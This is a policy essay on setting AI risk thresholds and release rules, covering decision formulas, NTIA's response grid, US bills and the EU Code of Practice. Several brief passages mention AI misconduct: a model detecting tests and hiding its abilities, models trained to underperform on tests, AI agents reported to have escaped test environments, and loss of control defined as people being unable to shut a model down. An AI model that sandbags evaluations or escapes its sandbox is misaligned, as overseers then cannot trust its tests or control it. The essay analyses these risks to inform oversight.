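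*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that several companies test their models for skills such as finding software flaws, but that few published risk models explain how those skills might cause harm. The paper develops a risk model for self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which did enormous damage in 2017.

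### Choosing the scenario and the tolerance

A less severe scenario sometimes gives a more useful threshold than the worst one. Another study from the same centre, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, considers attacks that cause $100 billion and $10 billion in damage. The most capable states may already be able to carry out the larger attacks, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside open conflict, so it is unclear how making such attacks easier for them would affect the risk. The smaller attacks appear to be qualitatively easier, and the study suggests that they may provide more useful capability thresholds.

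Officials also have to decide how many risks a single tolerance covers. The US once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. Separate tolerances in a portfolio also add up, so if officials tolerated 20 added deaths in each of 15 risk cases, they would be tolerating 300 overall, perhaps without anyone having agreed to that total.

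The time period also matters. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month period would fit the business year but could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

The invented tolerance allows 0.02 added successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average. Because it is based on expected deaths, it treats a 1-in-50 chance of killing 1,000 people as no worse than the certain deaths of 20. The Dutch nuclear regulator rejects this equivalence and requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. A government that shared this aversion to large disasters would need a stricter limit for the attack in the example than for a danger that kills people one at a time.

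Many industries use two thresholds to account for the cost of reducing a risk. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Two thresholds suit AI better than one, because an official who doubts an estimate can ask for more precautions without having to declare the model's risk unacceptable. Critics call the "grossly disproportionate" standard vague, and it does leave a lot to argue about.

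### How far the comparison with nuclear power and aviation goes

Regulators in other industries publish very low risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

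Officials who want to borrow a risk limit from another industry would have to choose which one, because the limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference, depending on the industry and country.

Even the looser end would be extremely demanding for AI. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK treats an accident of this size as unacceptable if it is expected more than once in 10,000 years. The invented tolerance of one attack in 50 years is 200 times more lenient. Under the UK limit, the permitted rise in the success rate would shrink to 0.00005 percentage points, and a direct trial would need about 63 billion people in each group. The comparison is rough because the two limits cover different activities,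 but a more exact one would still require an impossibly large trial.

Engineers cannot test aviation's limit directly either. To be 95 per cent confident that a new aircraft design met the limit, they would need to observe about three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure. Instead, they measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a fatal combination would occur. The method works because aircraft use many similar parts for a long time, and because mechanical failures are not deliberately aimed at the weakest point in the design.

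AI has few equivalents to those records. At the Paris workshop that the UK's AI Security Institute held with the OECD, representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the comparison with AI developers and researchers. According to the OECD's write-up, participants saw two main obstacles to it. Frontier systems are new and constantly changing, with little data on past incidents, and they are general-purpose, which makes it hard to foresee what people will do with them. Another problem is that attackers try something else when a safeguard stops them, so last year's failure rate for that safeguard may be a poor guide to next year's.

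Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair argument against waiting for data before discussing thresholds, but a weaker one for adopting precise limits now. The US regulator's safety goals date from 1983, about 25 years after the country's first commercial nuclear power plant opened. The nuclear example supports starting the discussion early and collecting records of near-misses and small failures that later estimates can use.

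Measures of benefit are also hard to carry over from other industries. Maritime regulators used aviation data to calculate how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured benefit by airlines' revenue. An AI company's revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with its model, so a limit based on revenue might be too strict.

### The Berkeley proposals

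Two reports from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, go further than most in specifying how much risk is too much. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination. It recommends thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety.

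For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, their threshold is reached when a model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals to someone planning or carrying out an attack. For cyber operations, they describe a model with enough expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, and a change in attackers' methods that outpaces the development of defences.

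Much here depends on the meaning of "substantially". Raman and colleagues define a substantial increase as one that is more than detectable, because they do not want to punish developers who test carefully enough to find small effects. Their example of an increase that would be detectable but not significant is a 10 per cent improvement on a single measure such as accuracy. In the invented calculation, however, a 10 per cent rise in the success rate, from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, used up the entire tolerance. Better accuracy in a test may not improve an attacker's odds by the same proportion, and only a risk model could show how much it would improve them. Raman and colleagues leave such numbers to others, and some of their sample thresholds contain an "x%" for regulators to fill in.

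Raman and colleagues suggest that developers who plan to publish a model's weights might set the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They would set some thresholds without regard to safeguards, since users can often bypass or remove them. They would also set a firm limit earlier for weapons than for hacking, because a physical defence takes much longer to build than a software fix.

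If the confidence interval for a model's uplift includes the threshold, they want researchers to enlarge the sample. This is good advice for cheap cyber tests. In the hypothetical weapons case, the interval would include the threshold in any affordable trial, so officials would need a rule for acting while it was still unclear whether the model's uplift exceeded the threshold.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks for relying on words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without a clear baseline. The criticism is right, but it applies equally to the word "substantially" in the earlier report, which the same centre published and several of the same people wrote.

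The 2026 report lists what a good cyber threshold should specify, though it does not propose one. These details include the attacker's skill, whether the model can find previously unknown flaws, the kind of infrastructure at stake, and how much of the attack the model can complete without a person. Jackson and colleagues also warn against concentrating on spectacular attacks. A model that makes ordinary fraud slightly easier for very many criminals might do more harm than one that could, in rare circumstances, break into a perfectly defended network.

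To turn these elements into numbers, they recommend Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, in which the probability of each variable depends on the ones that lead to it. Consider a small network with invented figures for phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords:

- There is a 60 per cent chance that a model writes messages as well as an expert fraudster.
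- If it does, 5 per cent of the people who receive a message hand over a password. If it does not, 2 per cent do.
- The overall rate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 per cent.

If new tests raise the 60 per cent to 90, the overall rate rises to 4.7 per cent. If the tests stay the same but a study of real victims raises the 5 per cent to 8, the overall rate rises to 5.6 per cent. In this example the study of victims raises the overall rate by twice as much as the new tests do, which helps officials decide what research to pay for next.

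This kind of network combines test results, crime records and expert opinion, and its users can update it as evidence arrives. It can also make poor estimates look scientific. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often missing, that experts disagree about the severity of the threats, and that security companies may exaggerate a danger to sell protection against it. Somebody also has to revise the diagram when criminals change their methods. Jackson and colleagues add that society still has to decide what is intolerable, however good the estimates become.

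### What experts say

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked a wide range of experts how thresholds should work. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They could skip any question, and only about 130 answered those on how to justify a threshold.

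| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| A company may not deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |
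| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

These results mildly support deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, but do not support using risk thresholds as a strict rule. Participants said they were neutral on the strict rule mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. On who should decide, they preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, with an average of 1.08. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators, a narrower group, the most legitimate choice.

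Private-sector participants were less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for the others. Companies may dislike the idea because it would give outsiders a standard to hold them to. They may also know better than most how poor the risk estimates are. The survey results do not distinguish between these explanations, and only about a fifth of the participants who stated their sector came from private companies.

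Participants somewhat supported basing risk thresholds on those of other safety-critical industries (0.61), about as much as they supported using expert opinion (0.63) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). But they agreed somewhat more strongly that other industries' thresholds might not apply to AI (0.82).

The survey is better evidence about how to design thresholds than about whether to have them. Schuett and colleagues never directly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, and concede that their questions may have implied that they were. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper that proposed the derivation. Participants answered before most of the incidents and test results of 2025 and 2026, which might have changed some minds in either direction.

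### When the baseline moves

The formula measures marginal risk, so someone has to specify the baseline probability of success. As NTIA recognised, that baseline rises with every release.

In the invented example, risk can grow quickly if each model is compared only with the last one released. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 20 expected deaths a year. After twelve releases, the success rate could have risen from 0.1 to 0.22 per cent, adding 240 deaths a year, even though every model had passed. A relative limit would be worse. If each model could raise the success rate by 10 per cent of its current value, the increases would compound to about 430 added deaths a year after twelve releases.

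Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and consider it especially dangerous for open-weight models, which stay in the baseline permanently. They accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but they also want it compared with non-AI tools. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

Defenders of marginal comparison reasonably reply that a decision about one model can change only what that model adds. If an equally capable model is already free to download, blocking the new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. It would also be strange to hold the twelfth developer responsible for all 240 deaths. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others proposed a framework in 2024 that measures marginal risk against existing threats and defences, so the latest model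 need not be the only baseline.

Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because total risk would include crimes in which AI played no part. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than the same percentage increase for shark attacks.

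The reply is convincing for the twelfth model alone but less so as a policy, because the same reasoning would have excused each of the eleven models before it. A company could even use it to excuse a model on the grounds that a rival is about to release something similar. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Officials can avoid much of this by making two comparisons. Comparing a model with the tools available today shows what a decision about that model would change. Comparing the total risk with its level on a fixed date shows how far it has moved. If the total limit were 20 added deaths and the first three models each added 8, each would look acceptable compared with its predecessor, but the third would take the total to 24, over the limit. That would not by itself show that the third developer was more to blame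 than the first, or that blocking its model was the best response.

A fixed baseline takes work to maintain. Defences improve and may offset part of the rise in risk, so the estimate has to include them. The comparison group is a harder problem, because people who have used AI for years will still use what they learned from it in a trial where they have no access to the model. An agency that wants to use 2026 as its baseline would need to measure how well people perform without AI now, while it can still find enough people with little experience of it.

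## From a crossed threshold to a rule about release

When a model crosses a threshold, officials still have to decide how to respond. NTIA's *Appendix* works through one such decision. In its scenario, models let more people make a weapon, which raises the chance that someone inside the country makes and uses one. NTIA does not specify the kind of weapon. It treats expert scientists designing more potent weapons as a separate risk.

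### NTIA's grid

The template has two indicators, each with four levels. One is the expertise a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help. The other is how hard the materials are to get. Officials establish the current level of each and look up the cell where the two meet:

| Source of the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
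| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers stand for possible responses:

- 0: do nothing.
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model.
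- 2: restrict access to specific materials.
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models with certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data.

NTIA's web page numbers these responses from 1 to 4, but the grid counts from 0, so a reader who relied on the list would misread 1 as "do nothing". NTIA's example shows how the grid is numbered. If someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to make the weapon, with materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions, NTIA thinks the government should consider restricting either models or materials. The cell for that case contains 1 and 2.

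Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells, and in nine of those 11 officials could restrict materials instead. Restricting materials also moves a case to another row. If the government heavily regulated the materials in NTIA's example, the case would move to the bottom row. The response there is to do nothing if making the weapon takes a master's degree, but restricting models is the only response if an average adult could make it. NTIA does not explain the difference, but it makes sense because any licensing system will miss some buyers, and those buyers matter more when almost anyone could use what they bought.

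A new model can also change the assessment by reducing the expertise a person needs or by finding a method that uses more common materials. NTIA proposes that evaluators look for both.

The grid does not account for uncertainty about which cell applies. When the materials are heavily regulated, officials would do nothing if the weapon requires a master's degree, but would restrict models if a bachelor's is enough. If experts thought there was a 70 per cent chance that it required a master's and a 30 per cent chance that a bachelor's was enough, officials could not look up what to do in the grid.

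The grid also leaves out benefits. Two models that enabled the same people would get the same treatment, even if medical researchers depended on one and hardly anyone used the other. Ten of the 16 cells list several responses but no way to choose between them. NTIA offers the template only to show how a decision might work and would leave real risk cases to specialists, so these gaps hardly count against NTIA, but an agency that wanted to use such a grid would have to fill them.

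### Who has to prove what

The simplest release rule automatically bars a developer from releasing a model that scores above the threshold. Developers can predict the result, and officials cannot favour a friendly company. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that broad discretion over access to new models lets a White House reward its allies and punish its adversaries. But under an automatic rule, if a test error puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold, the release decision will be wrong too.

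Automatic rules work best when they depend on facts that are easy to establish. Senate bill S.2938, whose text is on Congress.wiki, would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced system unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. People will seldom disagree for long about whether a company has handed over its model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a ban announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would apply to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Somebody would have to decide which systems met that description, and people could disagree about it for years.

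A second kind of rule bars release until the developer shows that the model is safe enough. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and compare it with the work of three US agencies. The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves its production. The drug regulator reviews a medicine at several stages and keeps monitoring it once it is on sale. The nuclear regulator requires a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. A Senate bill from December 2024, now defunct, would have created a similar office for AI and banned the deployment of risky models (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024).

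This approach makes the company that knows the model best produce the evidence. But the company has to show that a model cannot do something, and failed attempts to make the model do it are only weak evidence of that. Depending on how strict it is, a regulator could always ask for more tests or accept very few.

Other rules only start a review. Crossing the threshold gives officials time with the model and information about it, and a false alarm takes up a few weeks. But officials who find a danger may only be able to make requests. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the voluntary reviews in the June order lack "real teeth".

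Several bills from 2026 would allow release unless the government shows that a model is dangerous. WLRN reports that under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a power to block models with a duty of care for developers. A bill that draws on Anthropic's proposals would require the Commerce Department to show a judge an imminent and foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people, according to *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian-language Mehr News article based on reports by Reuters and Politico.

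Such powers suit hosted models, which a company can switch off. They would usually come too late for published weights, because it is hard to prove that harm is imminent before anyone has misused the model. Some harm also happens before release. The July breach of Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but only for systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing.

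### How sure officials need to be

Officials can make two mistakes: they can hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one. Let D be the cost of holding a safe model, L the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Holding the model costs (1 − p) × D on average, because the cost arises only if the model is safe. Releasing it costs p × L. Holding is therefore the cheaper choice when

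p > D / (D + L)

The figures in this example are invented. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. Officials should then hold back any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous.

Suppose that 5 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and clears 90 per cent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test misses 10 of them. It clears 855 of the 950 safe models, so 865 models pass, and about 1.2 per cent of those are dangerous. At that level of risk, officials should hold a model even though it has passed. If the test instead catches 95 per cent of dangerous models, only about 0.3 per cent of those that pass are dangerous, and officials can release a model that passes.

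| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 1.2% (hold) | 0.3% (release) |
| Chance that a model that fails is dangerous | 30% (hold) | 33% (hold) |

With the weaker test, officials hold the model whatever the result, so they gain nothing by running it. The stronger test lets them release 855 safe models that they would otherwise hold. A test starts to affect the decision when it catches about 83 per cent of dangerous models. Nobody could tell from experience whether a test catches 80 or 83 per cent, because there are far too few dangerous models to try it on.

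Even with the stronger test, most models that fail are safe, which is a good reason to follow a failed test with a closer look instead of a permanent ban. More testing can also clear a model. If a model passed two of the weaker tests and their errors were independent, the chance that it was dangerous would fall to about 0.26 per cent. The errors would not be independent if the model detected both tests and hid its abilities each time.

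The cut-off also depends on how people weigh the two mistakes, so two officials could agree completely about the evidence and still make different decisions. An official who thought L was only 80 times D would release a model that had passed the weaker test, because the cut-off would be slightly above 1.2 per cent. A colleague who thought it was 99 times D would hold the same model.

### Difficulties with automatic rules

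A rule based on a score alone would treat every version of a model alike, although safeguards can make one version much safer than another. Officials can instead decide on each form of release separately. Suppose the developer of a hosted model could withdraw it early enough to prevent nine-tenths of the loss. L would fall to 9.9 times D, and the cut-off would rise to about 9 per cent. A model with a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous could then be released as a hosted service while its weights stayed private. The higher cut-off is justified only if the developer would notice the misuse in time.

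Waiting before publishing a model's weights has a value that the formula leaves out. Officials who hold a model for three months can still release it afterwards, when they will know more, but they cannot reverse publication. A developer could offer a hosted version first and publish the weights later if no serious misuse appeared. However, misuse of a screened service reveals little about what people would do once they had removed the screening. During the wait, testers would need to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks themselves and see how well it performed.

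Developers who know the test may also train a model to do badly on it without making it safer. In the example, tuning that cut the catch rate from 95 to 80 per cent would raise the share of dangerous models among those that passed from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent. Officials unaware of the tuning would keep releasing models that passed. Examination boards face a similar problem, so they publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret. AI testers could announce which ability they will measure and what score crosses the threshold, then write new tasks for each model. This is practical for short exercises but not for cyber ranges, which can take months to build.

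Restricting the model may be the wrong response, since controls on materials and repairs to software also protect people against models already in circulation. NTIA suggested making the systems that AI might damage more resilient. But defences take time, and some harms, such as fraud, don't require materials that a government could control. A temporary hold on a model can protect people until a defence is ready, which is a reason to give each hold an end date tied to the work on the defence.

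Developers abroad do not have to follow an American rule, and NTIA accepted that restrictions on weights depend in significant part on agreement between countries. L in the formula should therefore include only the harm that a hold would prevent. Suppose the harm would be spread evenly over two years, and an equally capable foreign open model would appear after four months. A hold would then prevent one-sixth of the harm, L would fall to 16.5 times D, and the cut-off would rise to 5.7 per cent. Officials would release models that had passed either test but would still hold those that had failed, at 30 per cent or more.

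Rules about foreign models help only a little here. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer announced in September 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, according to MeriTalk, but criminals could still download them.

Withholding a safe model can do harm beyond the developer's lost sales, because defenders cannot use it to find flaws and outside researchers cannot study it. Companies also care a great deal about how long a review takes. The White House originally planned to ask for 90 days of access in its June order but cut this to 30, and press accounts cited by Just Security describe the change as critical to calming the industry.

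If every model waits 30 days, though, users stay a month behind however many models appear. Part of the review can also take place while the developer finishes its own tests. But delaying a safety fix by a month would leave users with the faulty version, so any rule that covers modified models needs a faster route for changes that only add protection.

### What US law allows

A president alone cannot create a licensing system for AI models. The June order disclaims any such system, and Just Security argues that courts would have blocked one immediately because no statute supported it. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck calls voluntary review the "legal ceiling" without Congress.

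Mark and Scher explain why an agency would struggle to find the power in existing law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts have stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of the statutes they enforce. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher consider the Act a poor basis for keeping a product from the public. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it, so the question remains open.

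NTIA mentioned export law as another possible authority. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls this the first direct use of such controls on model weights. Export law concerns foreign access, so it is an awkward basis for a general release rule, although publishing weights online also gives foreigners access to them.

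A developer could also argue that a release rule violates its freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write them partly for other people to read, but not the weights, which only a machine can use. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, in which an appeals court distinguished readable source code from the object code that a computer runs. A serious counterargument is that a language model exists to produce text, and the Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive speech, even from foreign propagandists. The Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

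Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to assume strong protection. Courts may treat a licensing system as a restraint on speech before publication, which they can still allow if it has four safeguards:

1. Clear standards for approval or refusal.
2. Prompt decisions.
3. Access to review by a court.
4. A burden on the government to justify a refusal.

If model weights count as speech, a rule that makes the developer prove safety conflicts with the last safeguard. A review with no deadline conflicts with the requirement for prompt decisions, and a secret threshold is hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards. A published threshold, a time limit and a right of appeal would make a release rule easier to defend in court. Mark and Scher say that if courts found the rule content-neutral, it would not need these safeguards, and the government would have to show only that the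 rule was substantially related to an important interest.

Courts have sometimes accepted restrictions aimed at future harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect an argument about biological weapons to fare better under this precedent than one about losing control of AI.

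A direct ban on publishing AI research would face a much higher standard, because the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge applied a standard of this kind to stop a magazine from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing information on the same subject. A model developer might likewise become free to publish in practice because somebody else had published first.

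Even with a new statute, ordinary rulemaking is slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take another 90. These steps can total 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments, and open models have often caught up in less time. Congress can waive some of these steps. Agencies can also skip public comment when they have good cause. Aviation officials did this with a 2003 rule for revoking the certificates of pilots they considered security risks, and a court later accepted their reasons.

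An agency must justify its criteria even when an exception applies. Courts strike down rules that they find arbitrary, including rules whose stated reasons contradict the evidence. An agency that had recorded how it derived a threshold, and how far its experts disagreed, could defend that threshold much more easily than one that had picked a round number.

### When the government misses its deadline

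Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to work with the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to write regulations for "covered" models. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA access to such a model, and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

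The NSA would have 30 days to complete its review, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that it could get only one 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations to deploy the model. If the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

The bill went to two House committees and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The next Congress may be more receptive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. But according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of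 each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they could need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

Allowing deployment after a missed deadline would prevent the NSA from blocking a model by doing nothing and give it a strong reason to finish on time. The time limit would also help the Act satisfy the requirement for prompt decisions if a developer sued.

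The disadvantage is that models would get the least scrutiny when reviewers were busiest. If the NSA could complete two reviews a month and five models arrived together, it could finish only four in 60 days, even with every extension, and the fifth could be released unreviewed. A developer might also gain by answering questions slowly. Congress could remove that incentive by starting the review period only when the developer had provided everything the NSA needed, and pausing it whenever the developer caused a delay.

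In the invented example, an untested model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, five times the cut-off. A missed deadline would release it, even though officials would have held a model that had passed the weaker test and had only a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, an understaffed or hostile agency could keep a safe model off the market without giving a reason that a court could examine.

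Congress could choose different defaults for different forms of release. On the same invented figures, the cut-off was about 9 per cent for a hosted model that the developer can withdraw, so an untested model at 5 per cent could be released that way. The cut-off for published weights was 1 per cent, so their release would have to wait. To prevent an indefinite wait, the law could require the government to ask a judge for any extension and explain why it is needed.

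## Thresholds written by developers and checked by regulators

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could miss its deadline because it would have to test every covered model itself. The European Union and California leave most of that work to developers. A company lists the dangers of its model, sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model. Officials check its work. This is cheaper for the government, and the people doing the work know the model well. But the company, which has a product to sell, also chooses the threshold at which it would have to stop.

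### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced models, which it usually identifies by the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A Code of Practice, written by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part on these risks.

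A developer that signs the Code has to consider at least four risks for every such model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

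The developer must also look for other risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. For each of the four, the developer then defines "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger expressed mainly as capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The developer also describes the safeguards each tier calls for and explains why they would keep the risk acceptable.

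In an invented example, a developer sets its tiers for cyberattack risk at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of simulated company networks taken over, and its new model scores 44 per cent. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail, but it doesn't prescribe the size of the margin or where the tiers are set. If the developer chooses a margin of 10 points, it treats the score as 54 per cent, and the model needs the safeguards of the second tier. If another developer set tiers at 40 and 70 per cent with a margin of 5 points, the same model would need only the safeguards of the first tier.

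The release rule is strictly worded, but each developer applies it to its own models, using criteria that it wrote. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The AI Office receives the developer's framework within five business days of the company approving it. It also receives a report on each model, with the reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The samples are a good idea because they let officials see whether a "failed" attempt was a near miss. But the report isn't due until the day of release, and a developer acting in good faith may send a short version first and the rest up to 15 business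 days later. Officials may therefore find a mistake only after the public has the model, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, which could help officials prepare. If five companies all expected to pass their next cyber tier within six months, the AI Office would have a leading indicator that no single company could supply. The combined estimates would be of little use unless the companies' tiers were similar.

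The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list did not include Meta, or DeepSeek and Z.AI, two of the Chinese developers whose open-weight models have followed the frontier most closely. Meta objected that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the AI Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

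### What the Commission can do and has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

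So far the AI Office has asked companies for information. It sent two sets of requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

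On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but her officials lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

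A regulator that checks a developer's work depends on what the developer notices. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved. A company with poor monitoring could meet the deadline and still report months after the breach.

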